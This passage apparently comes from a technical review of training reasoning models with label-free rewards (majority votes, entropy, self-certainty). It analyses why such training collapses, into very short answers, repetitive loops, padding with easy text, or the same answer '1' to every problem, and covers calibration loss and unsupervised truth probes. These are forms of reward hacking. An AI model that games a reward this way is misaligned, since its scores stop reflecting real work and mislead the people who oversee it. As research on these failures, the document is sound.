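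This assumes that the individual errors are about as large as the correct gradients and have no common direction. The coherence ρ is the average alignment between the correct gradients of different prompts. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02, R falls from 0.48 for 16 prompts to 0.22 for 256.

Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base fit this account. Before training, the coherence of the correct gradients was 0.022 on prompts where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The coherence of the voting errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. To a first approximation, the update from voting still increased the expected reward for correct answers on 82% of 76 prompts in the first training batch where the majority was wrong. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the expected updates from votes and from reference answers pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

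The direction changed when the errors followed a common rule. Flipping the labels of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones ruined it, although flipping the same number at random did no harm. Rewarding confident answers also gave a measurably worse direction than voting, presumably because it favours the same kind of response on every prompt. The argument that wrong votes can be harmless therefore doesn't extend to confidence rewards in general.

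The result for voting also has limits. The comparison excludes prompts on which all responses were right or all were wrong, because reference answers give no signal there. It therefore leaves out the hardest problems, where voting can still reinforce a wrong answer. According to the paper, voting errors could also add up over repeated passes through the same prompts. In the paper's own training runs, reference answers gave better final results than voting.

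He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong before training. At a few early steps, one or two majority votes matched the reference answer, and after 100 steps none did, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems. Cancellation doesn't obviously explain the improvement, since there were hardly any correct votes to set the direction. Format might be part of the explanation, because a response without a readable answer usually can't match the vote, so even a wrong vote rewards the model for finishing its solution and stating a result.

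### Using the collapse as a measurement

He et al. use the eventual failure of majority voting to estimate how much a model would gain from supervised reinforcement learning. They train the model with majority votes as the reward and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the *Model Collapse Step*. A later step is supposed to indicate a better starting model.

Reward accuracy is the proportion of responses for which the vote and the reference answer give the same reward. A wrong response that disagrees with a wrong majority counts as a match, since both rewards are zero. Reward accuracy can therefore fall below 1% only when, for nearly every problem, nearly all responses give the same wrong answer.

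He and colleagues tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They also trained each model for one epoch on about 17,000 problems with reference answers and measured its improvement on the 2024 AIME. Models that took more steps to collapse tended to gain more from training with reference answers. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts and its chance in one attempt.

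The test used settings that speed up collapse, to reduce the compute it needed. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. At 32 problems per step, eight responses per problem and 7,000 tokens per response, that comes to 1.19 billion tokens. Supervised training of all seven would take 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

The reduction in problems used is smallest for the models that take longest to collapse. The model that collapsed after 14 steps used 448 problems, about 1/38 as many as the supervised run, but the one that lasted 195 steps used 6,240, more than a third as many. The seven models also fall into two groups, with no collapses between steps 22 and 112. This grouping can produce a strong correlation even if the measure ranks models poorly within each group.

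He and colleagues say that the method needs no reference answers. That is true of training, but their definition of reward accuracy uses reference answers, so detecting the collapse requires them. Unanimous votes would not be a safe substitute signal, because a model can also become unanimous on correct answers. Another difficulty is that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable longer than Qwen3-4B in a separate comparison. If collapse time measured only the quality of the starting model, the smaller model would have to be the better choice for supervised training.

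### How accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Majority voting can raise accuracy and damage calibration at the same time, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's leading answer has a 60% share on each of ten problems. The leading answer is right on six, and on the other four the right answer has a 20% share. The example applies three of the idealised full updates described earlier, with β = 1.

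| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses giving the leading answer | 60% | 97% |
| Problems on which the leading answer is right | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy of a single response | 44% | 59% |

Before training, the model's agreement with itself was a good estimate of how often its leading answer was right. After training, agreement overstated this by 37 percentage points. Single responses still became more accurate on average, because the total gain in accuracy on the six questions where the leading answer was correct exceeded the total loss on the four where it was wrong. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would show this improvement but not the worse calibration.

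In He and colleagues' training runs on the large training set, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. On the 32 problems where the initial majority answer was wrong, agreement approached 100%, but none of the leading answers was right. Because the reward is agreement itself, we can attribute the rise in agreement to training without a further experiment, but we still have to measure whether correctness rises with it.

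Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong MATH-500 responses after training. Scores were higher overall, but the model trained on self-certainty separated right from wrong better than the one trained on reference answers. This shows that confidence can remain useful for ranking responses after training, but not that the model is well calibrated, because the test depends only on the order of the scores. If a model had 99% confidence in every right answer and 97% in every wrong one, its ranking would be perfect, but it would be badly overconfident if it was right only 61% of the time.

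Under some settings, the most confident responses also became less accurate. He et al. tracked how often the highest-scoring response to each problem was right. With 16 or more responses per problem, this accuracy fell quickly for the rewards based on entropy, log-probability and whole-response probability, but stayed stable for self-certainty. The fall alone doesn't prove that confidence had become a worse guide, because the top response will also be wrong more often if all responses get worse. They also found that when they sampled at a higher temperature, the collapse under those three rewards came later and confidence correlated more closely with correctness.

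Zhang and colleagues describe training as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence. Their evidence is the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, this frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. They argue that losing some of these words helps the model finish its answer, but losing too many stops it from reconsidering mistakes. This is plausible, but word counts don't measure calibration, and the experiment didn't test whether putting the words back would restore accuracy.

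Lower entropy often accompanies overconfidence, which makes it tempting to treat entropy loss as the cause. But training on reference answers also reduces entropy, and Zhang and colleagues cite a formula fitted to such runs, in which accuracy rises as entropy H falls:

accuracy = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b are estimated from the training run. He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster with rewards based on voting than with rewards based on reference answers, so the speed of the fall might affect calibration. But the two rewards also differ in which answers they reinforce, which could damage calibration even if entropy fell at the same rate. Chen and colleagues came closer to changing entropy alone when they switched clipping on and off under random rewards, but clipping also limits the size of updates, and they measured accuracy, not calibration.

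## The degenerate outputs that score well

An overconfident model still tries to answer the question, but longer training on intrinsic rewards often leads to outputs that hardly attempt it, such as a bare guess, a phrase repeated up to the length limit, or the number 1 in reply to every problem. These degenerate outputs earn high rewards because the formulas measure only probability or agreement, and an output can score high on either without solving the problem.

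### Why likely text need not be good text

Text-generation researchers had seen this problem before anyone trained reasoning models on confidence. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with text from GPT-2, an early large language model. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by keeping several promising continuations at each step, GPT-2 wrote dull and repetitive passages. GPT-2 assigned lower probability to human writing, because people regularly choose words that are hard to predict. A phrase also became more probable each time the model repeated it, so loops reinforced themselves.

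The most probable text can be one that a model hardly ever writes. Suppose a model writes samples of 100 tokens each. In 999 samples out of 1,000, it chooses evenly between two sensible tokens at every step. In the remaining sample, it picks one of ten loops and repeats it with certainty.

- Each loop has probability 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 0.0001.
- There are 2^100 ordinary texts, so each has probability of about 8 × 10^−31.

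Each loop is therefore about 10^26 times as probable as any single ordinary text. A search for the most probable text will always find a loop, even though 99.9% of samples from this model are ordinary.

Reinforcement learning has to sample a loop before it can reinforce it, but training runs draw many samples. At the default settings of He and colleagues, each step draws eight rollouts for each of 64 prompts, or 512 in total. If one rollout in 1,000 is a loop, about 40% of steps will include at least one. When a loop scores far above the other seven rollouts for its prompt, and those seven have similar scores, GRPO gives the loop an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update makes later steps more likely to sample the loop again.

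A user can avoid the loops that beam search produces by sampling normally, because beam search doesn't change the model. Training a model to be more confident does change it, so even its normal samples can become loops.

### Short answers

Which degenerate output scores best depends partly on how the reward treats length. The table compares four invented responses, using the log-probability of each token.

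| Response | Log-probability per token | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 100 tokens at −0.5 | −50.0 | −0.50 |
| Bare answer | 5 tokens at −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.50 |
| Opening followed by a loop | 20 at −0.5, then 80 at −0.01 | −10.8 | −0.11 |
| Full solution followed by easy text | 100 at −0.5, then 200 at −0.05 | −60.0 | −0.20 |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise it. A reward based on this probability favours the bare answer over the full solution, even though the tokens in the bare answer are individually no more probable.

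The preference for short responses is extreme because token probabilities multiply. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a response 20 tokens shorter than another is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable. In a group of eight responses with different lengths, the shortest will therefore often receive almost all the reward. GRPO then makes that response more likely and the other seven less likely, almost regardless of their content.

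Long responses can also get a reward of zero because of rounding, if the training code multiplies the token probabilities directly. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10^−45 to zero. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the product falls below that after roughly 200 tokens, so only shorter responses can get a nonzero reward.

In experiments by He and colleagues, the whole-response probability reward produced this failure. The model's entropy fell and its answers became too brief. They suggest dividing by length, for instance with the average log-probability. In the table, this removes the bare answer's advantage over the full solution, but the loop then scores best.

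### Repetition

When a reward averages over tokens, easy tokens dilute hard ones. Take 20 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, followed by 80 looped tokens at 0.01:

(20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.108

The average has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.11, although the opening is as uncertain as before. If the loop continues for 980 tokens, the average drops to about 0.02. Lengthening the loop further keeps raising the reward, by smaller and smaller amounts, until the response reaches its length limit.

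Penalising summed entropy instead discourages the loop but encourages the model to stop early, because each extra token adds to the total. The first 20 tokens contribute 10 nats, and the total rises to 10.8 nats with 80 looped tokens and to 19.8 with 980. Whether "entropy minimisation" sums or averages over tokens can therefore determine which failure the reward favours.

He et al. tested two averaged rewards from this family, negative token entropy and average log-probability. Under both, the model padded its responses with repeated, highly probable tokens, and its entropy fell without a matching gain in correctness.

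A reward that averages the gap between the two most likely tokens over the whole response can have the same problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this reward on 279 programming problems. Its repetition ratio, their measure of repeated text, reached 0.18. The ratio stayed below 0.05 when they used any of the other three rewards they tried. The RLSF method measures the gap only in the final answer, so repeating text before the answer would not directly improve the score.

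### Padding with easy material

In the last row of the table, the model solves the problem and then writes 200 tokens of easy text, which raises the average log-probability from −0.50 to −0.20. This padding could be fluent, correct and free of repetition, so a filter for repeated phrases would miss it.

Zhao and colleagues saw this in their run with a frozen self-certainty scorer. When accuracy collapsed, the policy began to append a second, already-solved problem, and its responses became much longer. If a 300-token solution has an average self-certainty of 20 and the model adds 300 tokens with an average of 28, the score for the whole response rises to 24, even though the original solution is no better.

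In the same comparison, training stayed stable when the current model computed the reward. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward changing along with the policy. The formula itself doesn't prevent the exploit, because text that is easy for the current model still raises that model's average. A changing score may make the exploit harder to learn, but their experiment doesn't show that it makes it impossible. Rewards based on the trend of entropy can also favour padding, as the ETR and InfoDensity formulas showed.

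### The same answer to every question

A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers, so it doesn't directly favour short or repetitive text. Its weakness is that it rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, each earns 1. A model that gives the right answer in 70% of its rollouts, and various wrong answers in the rest, earns an average of only 0.7.

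Unanimity also removes the signal that could correct the model, because every advantage is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. A model that answers 1 to every problem therefore gets the maximum reward and no training signal toward any other answer. If it happened to sample a different answer, the vote would penalise that answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this outcome in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems, using majority votes over 32 rollouts in place of reference answers. Training on two of the sets at first gave about the same accuracy on held-out competition problems as training with reference answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems from DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the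 final performance achieved with reference answers.

The fall coincided with a sudden rise in both the voting reward and the divergence from the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with 1, surrounded by a few unrelated words or symbols. One response was "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1, and another was a row of slashes followed by a boxed 1. This happened even though the training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

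Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every prompt is an optimal policy for this reward. A model that always solved every problem correctly would also earn 1 each time, but the constant answer is easier to learn, especially on hard problems. It can also spread from one problem to others.

The surrounding text was close to random, so its entropy was high. Confidence rewards produce low-entropy text instead, and a reward for low entropy would have scored this text badly. The vote depends only on the answer, so nothing kept the rest of the response coherent. Voting can also lower entropy, as it did in He and colleagues' runs, but monitoring only for falling entropy would miss high-entropy outputs like these.

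The voting reward also doesn't require the reasoning to support the answer. A model could solve a problem correctly, write the constant answer at the end, and still earn 1 if the other rollouts ended the same way. Rewards based on reference answers also allow this mismatch to some extent. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models whose training reward levelled off quickly often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them. When trained on only eight mathematics problems with reference answers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it improved much less on other problems. The Llama models also kept more variety in their outputs throughout training, so varied text doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

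Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the votes once, from the starting model, and keeping those labels fixed. Training became more stable, and performance was comparable to that with updated votes. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only on problems whose label is 1. If those are 2% of the problems, its average reward is 0.02. But wrong labels are never corrected, and accuracy still fell to zero in He and colleagues' run with fixed majority labels.

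Freezing the reward thus had opposite effects in two experiments. Frozen votes gave each problem its own target answer, so the policy couldn't match them all by giving the same answer every time. The frozen confidence scorer had no target answer, so the policy could still raise its score by adding predictable text.

### Fewer different solutions

A model can also lose useful variety while each response still looks like a normal attempt. One way to detect this is pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. If training makes it always give the same wrong answer, pass@32 falls to zero, but average accuracy on that problem falls by only 10 percentage points. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy can therefore hide most of the loss.

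Jin and colleagues saw such a decline after training a model on code with the gap between the two most likely tokens as the reward. Between steps 80 and 105, its pass@32 on the 2024 AIME fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, or from 23 of the 30 problems solved at least once to 18. Over the same period, majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem, for a model trained with GRPO and test cases.

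In tasks with many good answers, such as writing a story, this loss would be a failure even if every remaining output were good. Suppose a model could write 1,000 equally likely stories in reply to a prompt, so that its choice of story had an entropy of 6.9 nats. A reward for low entropy over whole responses would be highest if the model always wrote the same one of these stories, regardless of which one it was.

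### Five rewards and their settings

The most direct comparison of these failures comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of five rewards. They used the same mathematics problems throughout but tuned the training settings separately for each reward. They tracked response length, entropy, accuracy on three sets of competition problems, and how often the answer favoured by the reward was correct.

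| Reward | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Whole-response probability | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Slow decline |

Training with self-certainty or majority voting did not collapse within one pass over the data. He et al. suggest that self-certainty pushes the model less aggressively than rewards that directly maximise probability, and that voting avoids artefacts in individual tokens because it uses only answers. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

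They also varied four settings one at a time, starting with the number of rollouts per problem. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the full pass with eight or fewer. More votes identify the leading answer more reliably, but they also push the model toward that answer more consistently. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a full pass at 64 problems per step takes only about 270 steps.

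Mini-batch size, the number of problems from each batch of 64 that contribute to each weight update, appeared to matter even more. Training was most stable with a mini-batch of 64, where the model was updated once per batch on fresh rollouts. With a mini-batch of 1, majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to stale rewards, since the model keeps changing while it trains on rollouts from an older version. But a mini-batch of 1 also means 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in 20 steps, so the larger number of updates could explain some of the apparent speed of the collapse.

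Voting became unstable sooner at lower sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1.2, it stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak accuracy because the samples were noisier. With self-certainty, that temperature was too high, and entropy stayed high while accuracy remained lower.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse under the voting reward by only about 40 steps. The penalty is weak at that weight, since an idealised full update would still multiply the odds of the leading answer by e^200. It also didn't prevent collapse under the entropy, log-probability and whole-response probability rewards.

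He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation, not an engineering problem. Their results strongly suggest that tuning these four settings isn't enough. Self-certainty is a partial exception, since it was stable at every number of rollouts they tried and did not collapse with a KL penalty. But it also brought little improvement in those runs, and it may have looked stable mainly because it barely changed the model.

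### Programs that become too short or too long

Experiments on code can help test whether these failures depend on mathematics. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. They compared GRPO using rewards from test cases with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Each confidence reward was averaged over the response, and responses were limited to 8,192 tokens. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

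The confidence rewards did well at first. With negative token entropy, accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100. With self-certainty, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 but had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

By step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the four confidence rewards, but only to about 5,300 under GRPO. All four rewards divided by length, so the lower total probability of longer responses can't explain this. More likely, the model cut the uncertain parts of its response. Suppose it writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning at an average entropy of 0.6 nats, then a 600-token program at 0.1. The overall average is 0.55. If it cuts the reasoning to 100 tokens, the overall average drops to 0.17, although the program's average is still 0.1.

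The other measurements are consistent with this. The density of words associated with reasoning fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, compared with 11.4 under GRPO. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, so short responses still contained some loops.

Early training may have raised accuracy just by shortening responses enough to fit the limit of 8,192 tokens. Responses initially averaged 7,300 tokens, so the model probably ran out of space on many problems before it finished its program.

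Other runs went to the opposite extreme. The worst result with negative token entropy as the reward came when Jin and colleagues trained on each batch of rollouts three times instead of once. Accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%. Responses reached about 8,174 tokens, nearly the maximum, and the average surprise per token was about 0.007 nats. Near-certain text that continues to the limit is what we would expect from repetition. A GRPO run that also trained three times on each batch, but with a looser clipping limit, reached 17.7%, so repeated updates aren't harmful with every reward.

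With one pass per batch, the number of rollouts seemed to affect whether the failure produced short or long responses. Under negative token entropy, 8 or 12 rollouts per problem led to responses of fewer than 1,400 tokens. With 16, responses had grown to about 8,100 tokens by step 160, and two of the other rewards showed the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the short responses reported at step 100, also from runs with 16 rollouts. The lengths could have fallen and then risen again, but Jin and colleagues don't describe this.

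Under negative token entropy, these long responses were still correct 13.9% of the time. A model may write a working program and then continue with predictable text, so reaching the length limit doesn't always mean it failed the task. A KL penalty prevented the long responses in this case, but the model's final responses were about 1,000 tokens long and its accuracy was 12.7%.

The collapse also made confidence a weaker sign that a program would pass its tests. At step 105, self-certainty training had raised the confidence scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than they did after GRPO training.

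Jin and colleagues tested whether training with real test cases could repair the damage. They took models from different stages of confidence training and trained each for 40 more steps with GRPO. The table shows the resulting accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

| Earlier reward | Starting from step 50 | Starting from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Negative token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
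| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 12.9% |

They conclude that GRPO can't recover the performance of the later models. That fits the results for self-certainty and average log-probability, but with the other two rewards, the later models came close to the earlier ones after GRPO. Degenerate outputs therefore don't always mean a model has permanently lost the ability to solve the problems. Even the early models did no better than GRPO from scratch, which reached 15.4%, so confidence training gave no lasting advantage.

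### What changes with the measure and the model

The reward formulas explain some of the differences between these failures. Whole-response probability strongly favours short answers, averaging over tokens can reward predictable padding, and voting can reward one constant answer with almost any text around it. But the formula doesn't fully determine the outcome. In the code experiments, the same average-entropy reward produced both very short and very long responses. The starting model's typical outputs and the training settings also affect which high-scoring output training reaches first.

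Across these measures, the reward keeps rising after the outputs have stopped becoming more accurate. The outputs also usually become less varied in whatever the reward measures. This is the choice of tokens for a confidence reward and the final answer for a vote, though with a vote the surrounding text can become more random.

The evidence comes mostly from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Within this range, larger models weren't reliably less likely to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also saw performance collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base on the DAPO problems. In He and colleagues' voting experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model from the OctoThinker family trained for about 40 steps longer before collapsing than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

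Earlier training and the choice of task may matter more than size. The DeepSeek model that deteriorated in the code experiments remained stable when He and colleagues trained it on mathematics with majority votes. Its reward accuracy stayed above 80%, while the reward accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. The two studies used different rewards and different tasks, so the results don't show which difference made the DeepSeek model vulnerable.

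The code results also include a clear counterexample. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a limit of 16,000 tokens, self-certainty reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO. On a newer version the two were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. On two other models, random rewards did about as well as the confidence rewards or better. Self-certainty's advantage on Qwen3-4B lasted until the run ended at step 105, so it would take a longer run to determine whether this model avoids the collapse or only reaches it later.

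## Why many problems drift to one answer, and what diversity terms prevent

Training on a majority-voting reward can be stable with a few dozen problems and collapse with a few hundred. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from the DAPO mathematics dataset. Every run made 600 updates of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the voting reward kept rising while the answers got worse. The model collapsed on 512 problems but not on 32 in all three random seeds.

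Small sets are normal in test-time training, where a model adapts to the same questions it has to answer. He et al. trained the model on 40 AMC problems, again with votes as the only reward. Both the voting reward and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on the 2024 AIME, which was not in the training set. A comparison run on about 17,000 DAPO problems, also with 40 problems per update, showed the usual rise and fall.

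They suggest that training on a small set causes local overfitting without changing the model's general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is weak support, because they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, and a larger divergence could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. Training can also be stable without producing correct answers, as in the run on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were wrong.

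### A race between separate and shared learning

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, an October 2026 preprint by Ding, proposes that training on one problem affects the model's answers to others because they all share the same weights. This would explain why the number of problems matters and why unrelated problems would end up with the same answer, which sharpening on a single prompt can't explain.

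The theory uses a much simpler system than a language model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability p. Training uses the majority-vote reward with three samples per problem. Let z be the logit of +, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update moves z in proportion to the *drift*

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when + is more likely and negative when − is more likely, so training pushes the model toward whichever answer it already favors on each problem. The push is zero at an even split, peaks at 0.096 when the favored answer has probability 0.79, and shrinks as that probability approaches 1.

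Ding then gives each of N problems its own parameter u and adds one parameter v that all of them share:

z_i = u_i + λv

The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number. A problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up, which happens less often in a larger set, whereas v changes with every update. Leaving out sampling noise, and writing η for the step size, the result is

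rate of change of z_i = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The coupling appears squared because it scales both the effect of each problem on v and the effect of v on each problem.

Suppose half the problems have a logit of 0.5 and the other half −0.5. Their drifts cancel, so v stays where it is. Now suppose sampling noise raises every logit by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4. The drifts become 0.067 and −0.047, which average about +0.010, so v moves further in the same direction. If the logits had started at 2.5 and −2.5, the same shift would give drifts of 0.055 and −0.064, which average about −0.004, so the shift would shrink. F peaks at a logit of about 1.32, so the shift grows if the logits start closer to zero than that and shrinks if they start farther away.

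Training on problems the model is undecided about amplifies a shared bias toward one answer, while training on problems it is confident about suppresses that bias. The model becomes confident on each problem as training sharpens its answers to it, but this takes time proportional to N, the number of problems in the training set. The shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so it has more time to grow when the set is larger.

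To find out how much, let the logits be a and −a, and let w be a small shared shift. Then w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F, and a grows at the rate ηF(a)/N. Dividing one by the other removes time from the calculation, and integrating up to the peak of F gives

total growth of ln w = λ²N ln(0.096 / F(a₀))

where a₀ is the initial logit. For a₀ = 0.5, the last factor is 0.514. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when the whole expression reached about 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold growth of the shift. The critical number of problems is then

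N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.514 λ²)

With a coupling of 0.3, the model can train on about 56 problems before it collapses. Halving the coupling to 0.15 quadruples that number to about 225.

### Tests in simulation and on a small Transformer

Ding simulated this system with real sampling and voting, starting from a correct majority on 80% of the problems. In collapsed runs, the voting reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%. As the coupling rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical size fell from 5,750 problems to 60, slightly faster than the formula implies. Initial confidence mattered as much as the coupling. At a coupling of 0.1, the critical size was 189 problems for an initial logit of 0.15 and 8,740 for one of 1.1. When every logit started at 1.4 or above, no answers flipped in any of 18 settings, even with up to ten times as much training.

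Sharing weights can also protect a model. If training on one problem makes the model surer of its existing answers to other problems, all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. When this effect is strong enough, the formula gives no critical size. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in language models. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The top-scoring responses to those six were mostly wrong, but the model's greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. Those two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so sharpening seems to have carried over from one problem to another.

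To test the theory on a real network, Ding used a two-layer Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it was right on 82% to 92% of new inputs. Ding then continued training on majority votes alone, in 924 runs.

One version of the network could not move all its answers together. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancelled any change that affected both equally. It collapsed in none of 168 runs. Ding then added a shared output bias. The network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs when the bias's effect was at least as strong as a typical problem's effect on itself, and in 132 of 168 when it was weaker.

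The ordinary version collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one setting, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the initial answers less certain, also led to more collapses.

The theory was much less useful for predicting individual outcomes. Ding's best predictor, based on measurements of the network before voting began, was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. It ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but one network it rated as almost perfectly safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the difficulty is that the theory treats the couplings between problems as fixed, when they change during training.

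Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and some results from language models are hard to fit into the theory. In the simulations, increasing the votes from 3 to 16 raised the critical size from about 550 problems to about 1,560, but in He and colleagues' runs, more rollouts made the collapse happen sooner. A higher temperature delayed the collapse in those runs, the opposite of its effect in the Transformer. The experiments differ in many ways, so the theory could still be right about why the number of problems matters while missing other causes of collapse.

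*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a response that appears to result from a shared direction. A model trained on majority votes correctly simplified a nested fraction to 109/33 and added the numerator and denominator to get 142, so its reasoning still depended on the problem. It then gave 0 as its final answer, which no longer depended on the problem.

### Rewarding confident answers that differ between prompts

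If a model gives every problem the same answer, an obvious correction is to reward variety across problems. Rewarding variety alone would encourage random answers, so the standard objective has two parts:

score = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the answers to each prompt

The score is high when the model is sure of its answer to each prompt but gives different answers to different prompts. This quantity is called the *mutual information* between prompt and answer. Ding traces its use in unsupervised classification to Bridle and colleagues (1991) and Gomes and colleagues (2010).

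Suppose the right answer is yes for half of the prompts and no for the other half. The table scores four policies in bits.

| Policy | Entropy of the average | Average entropy per prompt | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Confident and right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Confident, with every answer swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

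The objective rules out both constant answers and random guessing. But it gives a policy that is always right the same score as one that is always wrong, because swapping all the answers changes neither entropy.

This reward can also rank a wrong policy above a mostly right one. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.8 on every prompt has an entropy of 0.72 bits per prompt, so it scores only 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The policy that is confidently wrong on every prompt still scores 1.

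Unbalanced questions cause a different error. If the right answer is no for 90% of the prompts, a perfect model scores 0.47 bits. It could raise its score to 1 bit by switching from no to yes on 40% of the prompts, which would cut its accuracy to 60%.

When answers are open-ended, a meaningless rule can earn the highest score. A model that assigned a different arbitrary number to each of 1,024 problems, and always gave that number as its answer, would score 10 bits. It would outscore a model that solved every problem correctly if some of the problems had the same solution. The objective rewards answers that are consistent for each prompt and varied across prompts, whether or not they are correct.

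### Looking for truth without labels

This ambiguity also affects attempts to find out what a model treats as true from its internal activations. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), trains a small classifier called a *probe* on those activations. It presents each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no". If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, the loss for that question is

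(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is zero when the probe gives one version a probability of 0, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything. The total loss is zero for a probe that is always right, but also for one that is always wrong or always accepts "yes". To make always accepting "yes" harder, the method subtracts the average activation of each version, which removes much of the information about which word was attached.

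Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) took the objection further in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proving that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question mentions a city. In experiments, they added a fictional character's opinion to each text, and the probe often learned to predict that opinion instead of the right answer.

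*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels instead of a probe. The model should be able to predict each label easily from the others. Giving every example the same label would make prediction trivial, so the method also penalises logical contradictions. In mathematics, for instance, it can't label two different final answers to the same problem as correct.

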